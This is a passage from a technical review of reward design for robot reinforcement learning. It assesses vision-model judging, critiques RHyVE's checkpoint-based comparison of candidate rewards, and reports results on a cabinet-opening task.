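A vision model can supply some of the missing information, as it did with the thrown package. But on high-scoring policies in the BIRD study, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for human ratings. The model was therefore least reliable on the policies that are most important to tell apart in a search. It also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the result, until people noticed the problem and rendered the clips again. If a model judging the clips can't see contact force, it should at least receive the force measurement.

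Before starting a search, a designer could hand-write a few plainly bad policies and compute the original reward each one earns. This check requires no training. If rocking in place scored highly, the original reward would need work before a language model tried to improve on it.

### When a comparison of rewards can be trusted

Even with a sound original reward, a search can compare candidate rewards too early. The reward that produced 0% success in the button-press run might still have been useful to a policy that could already reach the button. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how the best choice of reward depends on what the policy can already do.

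Their method, RHyVE, saves the policy at several points in training and makes identical copies of it, including its value estimates and the state of the optimiser. It trains each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, then evaluates all the copies on the same test. Wu and colleagues repeat this and call a result reliable if the same candidate wins at least 75% of the repeats and the lower confidence limit on its lead exceeds 0.01. If one candidate wins from the first reliable comparison onwards, RHyVE uses it throughout. If another candidate starts winning later, RHyVE switches to it. If the results stay unclear, it doesn't switch.

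The main task, opening a cabinet with a robot arm, had three hand-written candidates. The table shows the winner of each reliable comparison and a dash for each unreliable one.

| Length of the trial training | Checkpoint 500 | Checkpoint 1,000 | Checkpoint 1,500 | Checkpoint 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 updates | – | – | A | – |
| 100 updates | – | – | A | – |
| 200 updates | – | B | – | – |
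| 400 updates | – | B | B | – |

No comparison was reliable at the first checkpoint, which supports the main claim that weak policies can't be used to tell good rewards from bad ones. But comparisons at the last checkpoint were unreliable too, so waiting longer doesn't always help. At checkpoint 1,500, A reliably won in short trials and B reliably won in the longest ones, so even a repeatable result can depend on how long the trial lasts.

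The criterion is also lenient. The published agreement rates are all multiples of a quarter, which suggests four repeats. If three rewards were equally good, there would be a one-in-three chance that one of them won at least three of the four repeats. The criterion therefore depends heavily on its second condition, which concerns the size of the lead.

Wu and colleagues then compared ways of using the rewards, running each one eight times. The dense reward gives the arm frequent guidance, and the task reward matches the actual goal more closely.

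| Training | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward throughout, plus the computing time RHyVE uses for trials | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Dense reward for 50 epochs, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward for 100 epochs, then task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The early switch gave the best results, but its peak success wasn't significantly different from that of using the task reward throughout (p = 0.305). Extra computing time alone accounts for about 70% of that difference, though it didn't improve final success. The timing is also hard to reconcile with the method, because the best schedule switched at epoch 50, while the first reliable comparison came at checkpoint 1,000, apparently counted in the same units. In a separate set of eight runs, switching at epoch 50 reached a peak of only 0.185, compared with 0.419 for switching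 at epoch 1,000.

Results also varied with rewards written by language models. With one set of candidates, 50 epochs on an early reward raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639. With another set, peak success rose only from 0.145 to 0.207. The best candidate changed during training in half of cases for the first set and seven-eighths for the second, so a single early comparison would often have picked a reward that later fell behind.

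RHyVE's trials also become less reliable as the number of candidates grows. On the cabinet task, they identified the best of three or five candidates every time, but the best of ten only half the time, and testing ten took more than three times as long as testing three. Eureka writes 16 candidates in each round. In a block-stacking task where every policy failed almost completely, the trials gave no basis for comparing candidates.
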